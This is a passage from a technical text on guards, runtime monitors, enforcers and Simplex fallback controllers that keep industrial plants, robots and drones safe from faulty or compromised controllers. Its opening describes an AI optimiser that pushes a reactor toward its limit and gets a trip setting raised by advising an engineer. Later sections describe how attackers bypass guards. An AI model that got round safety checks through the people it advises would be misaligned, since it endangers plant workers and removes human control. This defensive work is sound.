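The same question of authority arises when a plant adds artificial intelligence (AI). Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that the risk depends on what a model may change as well as on how capable it is. A model that only predicts when a pump will need repair can mislead an engineer, but a model that can change a reactor's temperature target can directly overheat it. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, would let AI optimise and coordinate the process, but never change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass a safeguard.

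Government guidance is also cautious, though less specific about who may change a safety system. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It warns that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

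CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They recommend sending data out of the industrial network without giving the AI system permanent access to it, and using one-way transfer when the data goes to business networks. The guidance allows some learned models near the equipment, such as small predictive models that run on modern PLCs for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state.

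All of this is voluntary, and the guidance has no equivalent of Koelemij's ban on changing trip settings. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other US agencies published a separate guide on "zero trust" in industrial systems. Zero trust means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. By contrast, the internal components of the robot that Quarta and colleagues tested accepted one another's messages without checking them.

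Preventing an AI from changing the trip settings may not be enough if it advises the people who can. Suppose an AI optimiser runs a reactor close to its limit to increase output, and the shutdown system starts to trip every week. The optimiser then recommends raising the trip temperature by 5 °C. If an engineer agrees, the optimiser has changed the safety system without having access to it. Before changing the setting, the engineer should recalculate the limit from the reactor's chemistry and cooling capacity, using data that did not come from the optimiser.

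## Guards and runtime monitors on the command path

A guard sits between the controller and the actuator, checks every command, and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. It acts earlier than a shutdown system, which usually does nothing until the plant passes a limit. The guard protects the plant only if no command can reach the actuator by another path, which is the first premise from the opening section.

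James Anderson set out the requirements for such a component in a 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force. His "reference monitor" checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach a file or device without it. It must also be tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely. These requirements match the first, second and fifth premises. The other three premises concern the physical plant, which keeps moving after the guard refuses a command.

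It is hard to ensure that a guard on a machine is "always invoked", because commands can arrive by several routes. If a guard sits on the cable between a robot's controller and a motor drive, the drive may still accept commands from the handheld control unit, through a service port, or as a voltage on an input that an engineer used years ago and forgot. The designer has to list all these inputs and either disconnect each one or route it through the guard.

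A guard needs to check changes to settings as well as commands. If the controller can change the gear ratio stored in the drive from 100 to 200, the motor will turn twice as fast for the same commanded joint speed, and a guard that checks only commands will allow it because the commanded speed is within the limit.

### Reporting and acting

A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the system breaks a rule, whereas a guard prevents the command from taking effect. A monitor can therefore work by only reading data from the system. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes a version of the R2U2 monitor that runs on an FPGA already built into a drone. It only reads sensor values from the drone's internal data bus, so adding it requires no changes to the flight software and no extra hardware.

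A fault in a passive monitor is unlikely to disturb a drone's flight. A guard must be in the command path, so if it fails, it either passes every command or blocks them all. Blocking them all is usually right for a robot arm with good brakes, but it would crash a drone.

A monitor is limited because somebody has to respond to its alarm. In the opening section's tank, the water rises by up to 2 centimetres a second. If an alarm sounds at 187 centimetres, the water can reach the rim at 200 in 6.5 seconds, probably before an operator has worked out what is wrong. Monitors suit slower problems, such as a pump that takes longer each week to fill the tank. Engineers can also run a new guard as a monitor for a few weeks to count how many harmless commands it would have blocked.

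### From a written rule to a check

A chip can't check a rule such as "the tank mustn't stay too full for long" until somebody makes it exact. Temporal logic is a notation for doing this. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) names two versions that can express rules about real time, metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic. In either, an engineer could write

□ ◇[0,2] (*x* ≤ 180)

where *x* is the water level in centimetres. The square means "at every moment", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 2 seconds". The rule therefore allows the water to rise above 180 centimetres, provided it is back at or below that level within 2 seconds.

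The table applies the rule to six readings taken one second apart. The margin is 180 minus the level, so it is negative when the water is too high. The last column gives the largest margin among the current reading and the next two.

| Time (s) | Level (cm) | Margin (cm) | Best margin within 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 179 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 182 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 183 | −3 | 5 |
| 4 | 178 | 2 | not yet known |
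| 5 | 175 | 5 | not yet known |

The smallest number in the last column is the robustness value, which shows how far the readings are from breaking the rule. Here it is 1, which is positive, so the tank has kept to the rule so far, but an error of slightly more than 1 centimetre could change the answer. If the true level was always 1.5 centimetres above the reading, then at 1, 2 and 3 seconds the level was 180.5, 183.5 and 184.5, and the water stayed too high throughout. With a sensor that may read 3 centimetres low, the designer should require a robustness value of at least 3.

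Suppose the level at 4 seconds had been 181 instead of 178. The best margin for the row at 2 seconds would then be −1, so the tank would have broken the rule. A slightly slower valve could have caused this. The original value of 1 did not reflect that risk because it accounts for errors in the level, not in the timing.

The monitor can't evaluate the reading taken at 2 seconds until the 4-second mark. That delay may be acceptable in a monitor, but by then the water has been too high for 2 seconds. A guard needs a rule it can apply as soon as a command arrives, such as "block any command to open the inlet valve when the level is above 170". The designer has to use the recoverable set to choose that number, so that the water stops rising in time.

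### Where the check runs

The same check can run in several places, and its position determines what an attacker who has taken over the control program must do next.

| Where the check runs | What the attacker still has to break |
|---|---|
| In the control program | Nothing, because whoever can rewrite the program can delete the check |
| Under a hypervisor, software that divides one computer among several systems | The hypervisor |
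| In a protected mode of the processor | The protected software, or the code that switches between modes |
| On a separate chip | The chip's configuration, or the way it handles incoming data |
| In the motor drive | The drive's own software or settings |

Lerner (2015), in *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, argues that a hypervisor's only security advantage over an ordinary operating system may be that it is simpler, and that commercial hypervisors are probably still too complex to prove correct. Developers have proved a few very small kernels correct, including seL4, but most machines don't run one.

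Protected modes have a similar problem. ARM's TrustZone divides a processor's software into a normal zone and a secure zone, which take turns on the same hardware. Lerner cites a flaw in one version of the secure zone's software. It let an attacker who already controlled the normal operating system write to memory that was supposed to be out of reach, and possibly run code there. A check stored in that memory would have been no safer than the control program.

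A separate chip shares no processor or memory with the controller, so the attacker can only send it data. A check in the motor drive is even harder to bypass, because every command to turn the motor ends up there, whichever input it came through. But the drive has little information beyond its own motor's speed, position and current, so it can limit how fast a joint turns but can't detect whether the gripper is above a table or somebody's hand. A designer may therefore want simple limits in each drive and a guard with more information further up the command path.

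### TAIGA

In his Virginia Tech dissertation, Lerner develops TAIGA (Trustworthy Autonomic Interface Guardian Architecture), a guard on a separate chip or in a separate part of the same chip. He describes it as a digital version of a mechanical interlock. Lerner assumes that an attacker may send malicious commands from a supervisory computer, put malware in the controller's code, flood the controller's connections with messages, or interfere with the links to sensors and actuators. He excludes physical attacks and assumes that there is an accurate specification of what the plant is allowed to do.

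Lerner sets five trust requirements for a component of this kind:

1. Engineers analyse the source code and implementation of the whole component.
2. The component has its own hardware for computing, memory and internal communication, and doesn't rely on outside components to do part of its work.
3. It exchanges data with untrusted parts only through isolated hardware queues of limited size.
4. Nothing can bypass or disable it, and it offers only a fixed set of services.
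5. Nobody can change its critical functions, such as the rule checks, without physical access or a provably secure method.

The fourth requirement is largely the same as Anderson's "always invoked". The second, third and fifth give more detail on what makes a component tamper-proof. The queues matter because a compromised controller can fill a queue with bad commands but can't use it to overwrite the guard's memory.

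#### The cargo robot

Lerner's first example is a small robot on treads that stands in for one carrying hazardous cargo. It follows lines on the floor between two stations, picks up cargo at one and puts it down at the other. The controller runs Linux on one circuit board and accepts commands over a network. The guard is on a second board, connected to the first only by a serial link with a queue in each direction.

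When a command arrives, the guard first checks it against fixed limits, such as a maximum motor speed. It then applies rules that depend on which step of the job the robot has reached. For example, after the robot has grabbed the cargo, the guard accepts only servo motor positions from 500 to 750, and after the robot has dropped it, only positions from 1,200 to 2,500. If a command breaks a rule, a backup controller takes over and returns the cargo to the station it came from.

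A compromised controller could also do harm by withholding a command, such as the command to stop the robot. The designer therefore lists the safety-critical commands that the guard should expect at each step. If one of them doesn't arrive in time, the backup controller takes over.

TAIGA works out the current step from the sensor readings instead of relying on the controller to report it. Otherwise, a compromised controller could defeat the guard by reporting "dropped" while the robot was still carrying the cargo.

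During a test run, Lerner and his colleagues injected malicious servo commands, and the guard blocked all of them. This is good evidence that the guard enforces its rules. But because the team chose both the rules and the attacks, the test is weak evidence that the rules cover every way of dropping the cargo.

The rule checks are circuitry, but the protected side also includes ordinary software. A small operating system on the second board tracks the current step and passes approved commands to the motors. An attacker who ran code there could bypass the rule checks. To run code there, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw using only commands that pass the guard, which is much harder than attacking a Linux computer over a network.

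#### Changing the limits safely

A guard needs adjusting as the plant ages, or it becomes a nuisance, but it fails the second premise if anybody can adjust it remotely. TAIGA allows remote changes to certain numbers, but not to the code that uses them. The guard first checks that an update comes from somebody with the right cryptographic key. It then compares the new number with a minimum and maximum that no update can change.

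Lerner demonstrates this with a motor simulated in software, whose speed is in arbitrary units. The limit on its average speed starts at 2.0, and an update can set it anywhere from 0 to 3.2. Someone who stole the key could raise the limit no higher than 3.2. They could also lower it to 0, which would make any forward rotation a violation and leave the backup controller in charge. The protection against a thief is this outer range, so the designer must ensure that the motor is safe at 3.2 and that the plant can tolerate running on the backup.

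In the demonstration, the controller commands a speed increase from 1.0 to 2.5 while the limit is 2.0, and the backup controller takes over and holds the motor at about 1.3. An update then raises the limit to 2.75. After a 150-millisecond probation period, the original controller regains control of the motor and increases the speed to 2.5. Later it commands 5.0, and the backup takes over again.

Between these events, the speed briefly exceeds 2.75 and the guard does nothing. This is consistent with the rule, which limits the average speed over 400 milliseconds, half of them measured and half predicted by simulation. Averaging prevents a single noisy reading from stopping the motor. But a motor that ran at 1.0 for 300 milliseconds and at 8.0 for 100 would average 2.75. If a short burst of speed can break the machine, the designer needs a second rule that limits the peak.

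#### Delay and circuit area

In the robot, the rule checks take 2 to 7 ticks of a 150-megahertz clock, at most 47 billionths of a second. The link between the boards takes much longer. With a 50-megahertz clock, it brings the total delay for a command to about 1.4 millionths of a second, in which time an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.4 thousandths of a millimetre. In the single-chip motor example, TAIGA takes about 1 millionth of a second per reading, and the readings are a thousandth of a second apart.

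The robot's rule checks occupy 247 of the chip's 17,600 lookup tables, the small blocks that carry out its logic. The backup controller needs another 1,256. The motor version uses 10,260, about 19 per cent of those on a larger chip. TAIGA's own components take 6,229 of these, and a small processor that communicates with the outside world takes most of the rest. These figures suggest that neither speed nor space is a serious obstacle to using guards like TAIGA. Writing correct rules and closing every other path to the actuators probably takes more effort.

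The motor version also shows how a bypass can arise. Lerner built it on a commercial chip with a single shared bus, so the main processor can send commands to the circuits that control the actuators without going through TAIGA. He says it is straightforward to make the chip reject such attempts. But the mechanism that rejects them must be one that software on the main processor can't switch off. Otherwise, a compromised controller could switch it off and bypass TAIGA. The robot's two boards avoid this problem because the controller's board has no connection to the motors.

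### Enforcers for networked PLCs

Industrial plants often have several PLCs that send requests to one another, so malware in one can cause trouble through another. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, give each PLC its own guard, called an enforcer. They assume malware may control any number of the PLCs and coordinate its actions among them. The enforcers have no internet or USB connection, and nobody can change their rules while they run, so they are stricter than TAIGA in this respect.

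An enforcer is a form of the edit automaton from the section on safety invariants. In each cycle it passes the sensor readings to the PLC, discards any command that the rule forbids, and then issues any required command that the PLC left out. These steps take time, so Lanotte and colleagues assume that each PLC finishes in less than half of the longest permitted cycle.

A program generates the enforcer from the rule, and Lanotte and colleagues prove several guarantees about the result. The two most important are transparency and soundness. Transparency means the enforcer changes nothing as long as the PLC follows the rule. Soundness means the sequence of actions leaving the enforcer obeys the rule, whatever the PLC does. The enforcer also never leaves the PLC stuck, provided the rule and the PLC allow the same waiting time at the start of each cycle. Every cycle ends after a limited number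 of actions, and the guarantees still hold when the PLC is part of a network.

Generating an enforcer for combined rules can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the work grows with *m* to the power *k* + 1, where *m* measures the size of the combined rule and *k* is the number of times it joins two rules with "and". For *m* = 50, this value is 2,500 with one "and" and 6.25 million with three.

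#### Five attacks on a water plant

Lanotte and colleagues tested the enforcers on a simulated plant with three water tanks, based on a real water-treatment testbed. Three small computers acted as the PLCs and three FPGA boards as the enforcers. A valve lets water flow from the first tank towards the second. The second PLC requests water, but the first PLC controls the valve.

| Compromised PLC | What it does | Possible harm | Rule that prevents it |
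|---|---|---|---|
| First | Never closes the valve | The second tank overflows | Close the valve in the same cycle as the request to close it |
| Second | Treats the second tank as emptier than it is | The second tank overflows | Keep asking for the valve to close for a set time after the tank gets full |
| First | Opens and closes the valve rapidly | The valve wears out | Don't both open and close the valve within 10 seconds |
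| Second | Alternates requests to open and close the valve | The valve wears out | The same 10-second rule, on the first PLC |
| Third | Runs a pump when the third tank is empty | The pump breaks | Keep the pump off for a set time after the tank runs low |

The first attack initially succeeded. The original rule for the first PLC switched off the supply pumps whenever the first tank was full but didn't mention the valve, so the second tank overflowed even though the enforcer applied the rule correctly. The overflow stopped only after the researchers added the rule in the table. The soundness proof was correct throughout, because it concerns whatever rule the engineers write. It doesn't address the sixth premise, that the rule prevents the harm.

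The 10-second rule works against both valve attacks because the enforcer on the first PLC applies it at the last point before the valve. The enforcer stops rapid switching regardless of where the command came from, so the second PLC needs no rule of its own to protect the valve.

The tests apply the 10-second rule and the rule about closing on request separately, but in a real plant the two could conflict. If a request to close arrives 3 seconds after the valve has opened, the valve must close to satisfy the request, but the 10-second rule forbids it. The designer could set the "full" mark low enough for the second tank to hold another 10 seconds of inflow, or let the valve close early when the tank is nearly full, since a little wear on the valve is better than a flood.

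The guarantees also hold only if every message to and from a PLC passes through its enforcer, which depends on the cabling. If a PLC and a valve are plugged into the same network switch, the PLC may be able to send commands to the valve directly.

Lanotte and colleagues exclude false sensor signals from their attacker model, unless they are falsified inside the PLC. In the second attack, the enforcer still receives the true water level because it sits between the sensor and the PLC. If someone tampered with the sensor so that it never reported a full tank, the enforcer would never require the valve to close, and the second tank could overflow even though every rule was satisfied.

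### Monitors on drones and the cost of writing rules

Aircraft engineers have also put monitors into hardware, partly because a chip can check many rules at once without slowing the flight computer. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, developers have integrated the tools R2U2 and Copilot into an aircraft. Like the water-level rule above, R2U2's rules can refer to future times.

*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor that runs on an FPGA in the superARTIS drone. Engineers write its rules in RTLola, a language for defining new streams of values, such as a running average, from incoming sensor readings. The monitor raises an alarm when one of these values breaks a limit. RTLola comes with formal guarantees on how much of the chip's resources a monitor will use. A monitor that ran out of memory during a flight would stop checking even if its rules were correct.

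People still have to write the rules. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), which reports on earlier work with drones, calls this "extremely difficult and expensive", but finds immense benefits for testing and for documenting how the aircraft should behave. Even for a rule as simple as "the two speed sensors must agree", the writer must decide how far apart the readings may be, for how long, and what to do when one is missing.

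### LabGuard

Chemistry laboratories already have plenty of written rules, but for human readers. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate these rules into checks on a robot's actions. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the translation has to specify six things:

- the type of rule, which here is chemical incompatibility
- the substances
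- the actions it applies to, such as pouring and mixing
- the condition to check, which is that the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- how serious a violation is
- whether to block the action or only change it

Ordinary code then turns this translation into a runtime check. The language model isn't involved while the robot is moving, so it can't mistranslate a rule in the middle of a task. But if it mistranslated the rule beforehand, the check will be wrong every time.

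Translation errors are common. The best version of the model reproduced the exact condition for only 23 per cent of rules from a type of document it hadn't seen in training, though some of its other answers may have meant the same thing in different words. It did better at identifying which actions a rule applies to. In a separate test with 70 unsafe scenarios, checks built from the model's translations caught 41. Checks built from correct translations caught 54, and the other 16 involved hazards, such as a reaction that gives off heat, for which LabGuard has no type of check.

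Yang and colleagues report that LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The robots had checks running in both cases, but the first figure comes from using translations by an untrained version of the model and the second from using translations by the full system. The comparison therefore measures the value of better translation, not how much safer a robot is with LabGuard than without it.

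In simulated laboratory tasks, LabGuard blocked or changed between 0.07 and 0.42 per cent of the robot's control steps, and the robot completed its tasks at least as often as without it. This is encouraging, because people tend to switch off a guard that constantly interrupts. But a guard that misses hazards would also tend to intervene rarely, and LabGuard itself counted the violations in these tasks.

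A pouring test that deliberately provoked unsafe actions is more informative because the researchers scored every run afterwards with a separate checker. LabGuard intervened in 3.2 per cent of steps, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. The robot completed the task in 40 per cent of runs with LabGuard and 10 per cent without it. With only 30 runs in each condition, the exact percentages are uncertain.

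Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation, where the software always has an accurate record of what each container holds. A real laboratory would have to supply that information, and a mislabelled bottle would defeat the check. LabGuard also ran inside the robot's control loop, so it can correct a learned controller's mistakes but can't stop an intruder who can rewrite the software. Most of its checks are table look-ups and comparisons with fixed limits, which engineers could probably move to a separate chip like TAIGA's. They would have to move the record of each container's contents there too, or a compromised controller could relabel bleach as water.

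## Fallback controllers

When a guard blocks a dangerous command, it has to send the actuator a different one. TAIGA hands the motors to a backup controller, but this helps only if the backup can recover the plant from its current state, which is the fourth premise from the opening section. A common way to meet this premise is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using simplicity to control complexity".

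### The Simplex rule

Simplex has three parts. The main controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe, perhaps because it is too complicated or is a neural network. The fallback controller is simple enough to prove safe but slower or clumsier. A decision module checks the plant at regular intervals and chooses which controller drives the actuators. Engineers have used the design in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012).

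The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the plant leaves the fallback's recoverable set, *R*. This set contains the allowed states from which the fallback can keep the plant in allowed states forever. It may be much smaller than the plant's recoverable set. For example, the moving axis in the section on safety invariants needed 0.25 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². With a fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 0.40 metres.

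*SOTER*, a framework for programming robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), gives an exact rule for switching to the fallback. The decision module runs a check every Δ. While the main controller is in charge, the module works out at each check every state that the plant could reach within the next 2Δ, whatever commands it receives. If any of those states is outside *R*, the fallback takes over; otherwise the main controller stays in charge.

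The module looks two periods ahead because both may pass before the fallback acts. After leaving the main controller in charge, the module can't intervene until its next check, Δ later. The fallback also runs on a fixed cycle, which may be as long as Δ, so a second period can pass before its first command. If the module looked only one period ahead, it could leave the main controller in charge at one check, and by the next the plant could already be about to leave *R*.

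Slow checks therefore reduce working space. If the axis's brakes act as soon as the fallback commands them, a Δ of 0.05 seconds gives the 0.25 metres above, while a Δ of 0.1 seconds would require the decision module to switch at 0.44 metres.

### Switching back

Switching to the fallback controller is easier than switching back, because the module only has to check that the fallback can keep the plant safe from its current state, and engineers have analysed the fallback. Switching back gives the unproven controller control of the plant again for at least one full period.

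Desai and colleagues therefore define a smaller set inside *R* from which no commands can take the plant out of *R* within 2Δ. The fallback returns control only when the plant is in this inner set, and it must always bring the plant there in a finite time. Safety doesn't depend on that last condition, but without it a fallback could hold a drone motionless beside a wall until its battery ran out.

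If the thresholds for switching to the fallback and back are too close together, control may pass back and forth many times a second. Alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable, even if each controller keeps it stable on its own. Designers therefore usually leave a wide gap between the thresholds. In the SOTER drone, one fallback lands the aircraft when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, would no longer be enough to land from maximum height. The main controller resumes control only when the battery is more than 85 per cent full.

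### Unsafe controllers on a drone

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone, in simulation and on real aircraft. When a widely used third-party autopilot flew the unprotected drone between four points, the drone overshot at high speed and its path ran into obstacles. A learned controller mostly followed a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. The third untrusted component was a route planner. The researchers had added bugs to it that sometimes sent the drone through an obstacle. Each component that could cause a crash had its own fallback.

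On the four-point course, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 14 seconds with Simplex protection (40 per cent longer) and 24 seconds with the proven fallback controller alone (140 per cent longer).

In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres, the fallbacks took control and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The main controllers had control more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash, the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the computer hadn't run it soon enough.

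The crashes don't contradict the safety proof, which assumes that the fallback runs at least once every Δ. The software relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which don't guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes, which is plausible, but they didn't test one. The conditions were also easy, with no wind and only stationary obstacles whose positions the drone knew in advance.

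### When the main controller is hostile

The rule allows for the worst possible command, whether it comes from a fault or an intruder, but an intruder can also attack the assumptions behind the rule. Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as programs on one computer. An intruder may well try to rewrite the decision module, which a bug in the main controller is unlikely to do. They could also keep the processor so busy that the fallback runs late, deliberately causing what happened to the simulated drones by accident.

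The look-ahead also has to cover every command that the actuators can carry out. If the designer considers only commands that the main controller is known to produce, the module can let the controller work closer to the safety limit. That is reasonable when the concern is bugs in a controller the designer understands well, but an intruder won't keep to those commands.

A fault may also clear while the fallback is running, but an intruder can repeat the same attack every time control returns, or look for harms that the designer left out. Mohan and colleagues accept that Simplex protects only against dangers known in advance. For example, a decision module would have missed Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuge motors if it didn't check for it.

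### Checking the controller's timing

S3A runs the fallback and the decision module on an FPGA, and the main controller on a separate Linux PC. Mohan and colleagues built it for an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. The sensors and the motor connect to the FPGA, so the main controller gets its readings from the FPGA and can only propose commands to it.

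The FPGA also times the main controller. Control programs are usually simple and take almost the same time in every cycle, so extra code causes a noticeable delay. The PC signals the FPGA when its control task starts and ends, and also while it is idle, so that malware can't avoid the timing check just by running between tasks. The control task took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. The fallback took over if the timing fell outside that range.

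The timing check gives a much earlier warning than monitoring the pendulum. When the researchers sent the motor the most damaging voltage, a decision module that checked only the rod and cart took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack. The timing check takes at most 5.7 microseconds. It can also detect an intruder who hasn't yet done anything to the plant.

Mohan and colleagues say that the timing check detects any change of 0.6 millionths of a second. That seems slightly overstated, because a cycle that would have taken 4.8 millionths of a second could take 0.9 longer and still pass. They simulated malware with a loop of pointless arithmetic, which is easy to detect because it only adds time. An attacker who changed one number in the control program might not alter its timing at all. The timing signals also come from the PC, so malware could hide by sending them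 at the right moments. In either case, the check on the plant's physical state would still protect the plant, so the timing check is best seen as an early alarm.

False alarms are also a problem. On the researchers' ordinary PC, other devices using the same connection occasionally delayed the control task well beyond its normal range. The researchers expect hardware designed for real-time control to avoid this.

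### Restarting before harm is possible

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that runs the main controller and the fallback on the same computer and reboots it so often that an intruder never has time to do damage. Each reboot loads clean software from memory that nobody can alter while the machine is running.

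After a reboot, the computer keeps its network connections off while the fallback controls the plant and a second program calculates when the next restart must happen. The program sends this time to a separate timer chip, which accepts only one setting per restart. The computer switches on its connections and starts the main controller only after the timer is set. At the set time, the timer triggers the computer's reset pin, and no software can prevent the reset.

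Suppose the next restart is due in δ seconds and a reboot takes *T*ᵣ. An intruder may get in at once, and the actuators keep carrying out the last command during the reboot, so the attack can last for δ + *T*ᵣ. The setting is safe if three conditions hold whatever the intruder does:

1. The plant stays within its limits for the whole of δ + *T*ᵣ.
2. From wherever the plant has got to by then, the fallback keeps it within its limits for some further period.
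3. By the end of that period, the plant is in the fallback's recoverable set.

If no δ meets all three, the connections stay off and the fallback moves the plant away from danger until one does.

In the tank from the opening section, the fallback has to cut the pump's power by the time the sensor reads 187 centimetres, and the water rises by up to 2 centimetres a second. If the sensor reads 150 after a reboot, an attacker needs at least 18.5 seconds to fill the remaining 37 centimetres. With a 10-second reboot, δ can be at most 8.5 seconds, so the main controller would run less than half the time. At a reading of 167, the main controller couldn't run at all, because the remaining 20 centimetres could fill during the next reboot.

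Restarting therefore suits plants that change slowly relative to the computer's reboot time. Abdi and colleagues compared a bench-mounted model helicopter with a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Model helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe wait before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
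| Average share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

They then attacked both systems. On the real helicopter, one attack stopped the main controller at a random moment, another gave it false sensor readings, and a third turned off the fans as soon as the connections came on. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters when it was 45 °C outside, and the computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C.

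The guarantee assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the actuators follow the computer's commands. A reboot doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in, so Abdi and colleagues shuffle the order in which the software starts and runs its tasks to make the same attack harder to repeat. The guarantee doesn't depend on this shuffling, because it holds even if the intruder returns immediately.

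Some plants become dangerous too fast for any useful δ. Restarting their controllers at fixed intervals may still help, but it can also make an attack more likely to succeed. If an attack needs a minute to work, a restart every 20 seconds defeats it. But suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of working in the first 20 seconds after a reboot and no chance later. Without restarts, the attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Over 20 such periods, each following a reboot, the chance rises to about 64 per cent.

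### A neural controller behind a hypervisor

A separate computer for the fallback adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matter on a small robot. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put both controllers on one chip and use a hypervisor to keep them apart. One half runs the neural network under Linux and has the network connections. The other half runs the fallback and the decision module and has sole access to the motors. Three of the seven authors hold positions and shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

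The first test used another pendulum. The decision module calculates an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network when it drops to 0.1. It can also take over if the network's output arrives late. In 10,000 measurements, the output took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest barely met the 4-millisecond limit. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control, and the fallback restored the pendulum's balance.

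Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead, so their module switches to the fallback once the pendulum has left the ellipsoid, not when it could leave before the next check. They say that a proper guarantee needs a prediction, but that the processor had little time to compute one and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. In simulation, they varied the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent and found no state on the ellipsoid's edge from which the fallback couldn't recover. This makes a failure unlikely after a push, but it is weaker evidence that the fallback would recover the pendulum if a controller chose the worst command at the edge.

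The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that can reach about 3 metres per second. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles ten times a second. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stops it until an operator confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within a tenth of a second. They also drove it towards a wall at nearly full speed, and it stopped in time.

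To imitate an attack, the researchers doubled the neural network's speed commands from a maximum of 1 metre per second to 2. The rover weaved more, but the fallback slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without a collision. This was a mild attack, since the neural network was still steering along the corridor. The researchers had also made the side safety zones small so that the rover wouldn't stop constantly in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justify this partly by the neural network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, but that limit is part of the component they don't trust. The tests don't show what would happen if an intruder turned the rover towards a side wall at 3 metres per second.

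### A fallback that rarely runs

A better main controller triggers the fallback less often, so people have fewer chances to see it work. The fallback may go unused for years while brakes wear and operators fit heavier tools, until the recoverable set that engineers calculated no longer matches the machine. The drone simulations show that a fallback can fail at handover even when its proof is sound.

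Restart-based protection largely answers this objection, because the fallback runs after every reboot. Other designs can hand control to the fallback on a schedule, such as for one minute in every shift. That would reveal a dead processor or a broken wire, but it tests the fallback only in easy conditions. The handovers that matter start near the edge of *R*, where a failed test could wreck the machine, so engineers have to rehearse most of them in simulation.

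A robot that learns while it operates needs its fallback controller more often. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to move through a forest this way. Whenever the robot leaves a defined set of safe states, a fallback that doesn't learn takes over, and the learning controller trains on what the fallback did. These takeovers presumably become rarer as the robot improves. Because the fallback acts only after the robot has left the set, the designer has to draw the set well inside the real limits.

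### Forcing the fallback on purpose

An attacker who can't damage the plant may try to stop it instead. In the worst attack on the model helicopter, the intruder turned off the fans after every restart. The helicopter stayed safe, but its computer spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering, and the helicopter made no progress along its path. In S3A, a delay of a millionth of a second can trigger the fallback.

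This is partly unavoidable, because someone who has taken over the main controller can stop production anyway by sending no useful commands. The fallback makes the problem worse mainly when an outsider can trigger it without taking over anything. For example, a cardboard box was enough to stop the rover until an operator responded.

Requiring an operator's approval before the main controller regains control prevents an intruder from trying again every few seconds. But a single false alarm can then stop the machine until somebody arrives. A compromise is to let the system switch back automatically a few times an hour, and after that to keep the fallback in control until an engineer has checked the main controller and reinstalled its software.

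The damage from a forced takeover depends most on what the fallback can do. If it can only stop the machine, the attacker halts production. The SOTER drone's fallback could fly the whole course in 24 seconds instead of 10, so an attacker who kept it in control would cut the number of trips by 58 per cent. However, a more capable fallback is harder to prove safe, and a plant that stops for an hour may lose less than one that relies on a flawed fallback.

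## Shields that correct unsafe commands

A shield changes an unsafe command into a nearby safe one and leaves the main controller in charge. This is a smaller correction than switching to a fallback controller, which takes over the whole machine. With a fallback controller, a drone that strays slightly too close to a wall may fly without its main controller for several seconds.

A shield has to do three things: pass safe commands unchanged, replace unsafe commands with safe ones, and make each change as small as possible. A command is safe if it keeps the plant in the recoverable set whatever happens next. The first and third requirements keep the machine useful. Without them, a shield for an arm with good brakes could always command "stop", which would prevent every unsafe command but also keep the arm from doing any work.

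### A shield for traffic lights

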